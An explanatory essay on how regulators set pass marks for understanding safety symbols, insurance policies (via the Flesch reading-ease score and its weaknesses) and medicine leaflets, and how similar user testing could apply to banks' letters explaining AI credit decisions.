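The American standard for safety symbols has two pass marks. At least 85% of people must interpret a symbol correctly, and fewer than 5% may make a *critical confusion*, a mistake that could lead to dangerous behaviour. There is a separate limit on critical confusions because a person who takes a warning symbol to mean its opposite may walk into danger, while a person who does not understand it may ignore it or ask somebody.

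Researchers working for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested 20 symbols on 80 people. To pass, a symbol needed at least 68 correct interpretations and no more than three critical confusions. Only two symbols passed (CPSC, 2019). One that failed was meant to warn against breathing in a toxic vapour, but many participants thought it was about drinking the chemical.

Scores depended on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Another symbol showed a chest of drawers falling on a child who was climbing it. Under strict marking, 56% of people understood it. The figure rose to 80% when partly correct answers counted, such as saying that the furniture fell because its drawers were open. The symbol failed either way, but it would have passed a test based only on dangerous mistakes, because only two people made a critical confusion.

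A small test can easily miss such mistakes. If one reader in 20 would dangerously misread a text, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a random group of 20 will do so.

### Insurance policies and the Flesch score

Some American states require insurance policies to reach a minimum score on the Flesch reading ease test. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members regulate insurance in the states, adopted a model law in 1978 for states to copy. NAIC's *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995) requires a score of at least 40, using the formula

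score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means an easier text. A health policy with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 206.835 − 20.3 − 143.82, or about 42.7. According to NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), health policies must score at least 40 in Arkansas and 45 in Connecticut, and most must score at least 50 in Colorado. This policy would therefore be readable enough in Arkansas but not in the other two states. Alabama has no such rule.

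Insurers can exclude medical terms, words the policy defines and language the law requires when they calculate the score, though these may be the hardest parts of the policy. A translation complies with the model law if the English original does, however poor the translation is. Section 1501.260 of the Texas Insurance Code treats certain health insurance documents as being in "plain language" if they reach the required score.

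### Does a better score mean better understanding?

An insurer can raise a policy's score without making the policy any clearer, because the NAIC's method treats a semicolon as the end of a sentence. A policy with 30 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 32.6 and fails. If the insurer puts a semicolon in the middle of every sentence, the average falls to 15 words and the score rises to 47.8, enough to pass in Connecticut.

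The formula also ignores word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence of a policy would not change its score. It also doesn't take into account that everyone knows some long words and that some short words have a special meaning. For example, "hospital" has three syllables but is easy, while "rider" has two and means an addition to the policy.

Very long sentences and unfamiliar long words make a text harder to read, so the formula can help an editor find bad passages. *Making leaflets clearer*, an article on medicine leaflets, calls such formulas a useful rough yardstick but describes the EU's test with real people as more rigorous. The measures of computer code that Scalabrino and colleagues tested were poor guides to what programmers understood. The Flesch score may not do as badly on insurance policies, but an insurer would still have to test its customers to find out whether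 they know what their policy covers.

### Why 80, 85 or 40?

The European Commission does not explain why 90% of people should find the information and 90% of those should understand it. It offers the method only as an illustration and accepts that other methods may need different pass marks. The NAIC also gives no reason for its minimum score of 40, and it lets a state's insurance commissioner accept a lower score for certain kinds of policy.

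The foreword to *American National Standard Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011) refers to a required 85% without justifying it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves standards when the interested parties substantially agree, so the number at least had wide support. According to the foreword, the committee found that some symbols in its first edition had not reached 85%, and replaced, moved or deleted them. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* from IIID, an organisation for information designers, treats the draft version of the 85% and 5% limits as a guideline, because some messages are very unlikely to meet them.

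The FDA comes closest to giving a reason for its target, which it links to the medical consequences of a misunderstanding. But it does not say how serious those consequences must be to justify 95% instead of 85%. It explains its confidence level as the usual practice in statistics.

### Could regulators test explanations of AI decisions this way?

Much of the method would work for a bank's letters to rejected applicants. The bank could recruit people like its applicants, including some who read poorly, and ask them to apply what they read. Ben's notice gave only "income" and "employment" as the reasons for his refusal, so a good test question would be whether a steady job alone would get him the loan.

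A limit on dangerous misreadings would also be useful. A bank employee who sees a risk score of 0.794 and thinks it is the chance that the applicant will repay may approve the applicants least likely to do so. This is much worse than not knowing what the number means and asking a colleague.

Such a test could help specify what "sufficiently transparent" means in the AI Act, because that requirement is about interpreting a system's output and using it appropriately. But a patient can pass a leaflet test without knowing why the drug works. If a rule requires people to understand *why* a program reached its decision, the questions also have to cover what would have happened in different circumstances.

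The correct answers are harder to establish for AI. Someone testing a leaflet can prepare them in advance, because experts have already decided what the patient should do. But a bank's letter may give a clear but false account of how its program made a decision. Readers could then answer every question about the letter correctly and still be wrong about the decision. The bank should take the correct answers from the program itself, such as by changing Ben's employment status and running it again.

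Every patient who buys a given medicine gets the same leaflet, but a bank's scoring program may produce a different explanation letter for each applicant. Testing one letter on 20 people shows very little about the other letters, so the bank has to sample letters as well as readers. If one letter in 20 is misleading, a random sample of 20 letters has a 36% chance of including no misleading ones. The misleading letters may also go mainly to people with unusual circumstances, in which case the bank should test more of the letters sent to them.

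Finally, AI systems can change much more often than leaflets. The European Commission expects companies to consult patients again after significant changes to a leaflet, but allows them to rely on tests of similar leaflets where this is justified. A bank that retrains its program every month would need a comparable rule for its letters. Comparing their wording would not be enough, because they might still use the phrase "length of residence" after the program starts requiring five years at one address instead of two. Readers would understand the words as well as before, but those who had learned the two-year requirement would now give the wrong answer about how to get the loan.
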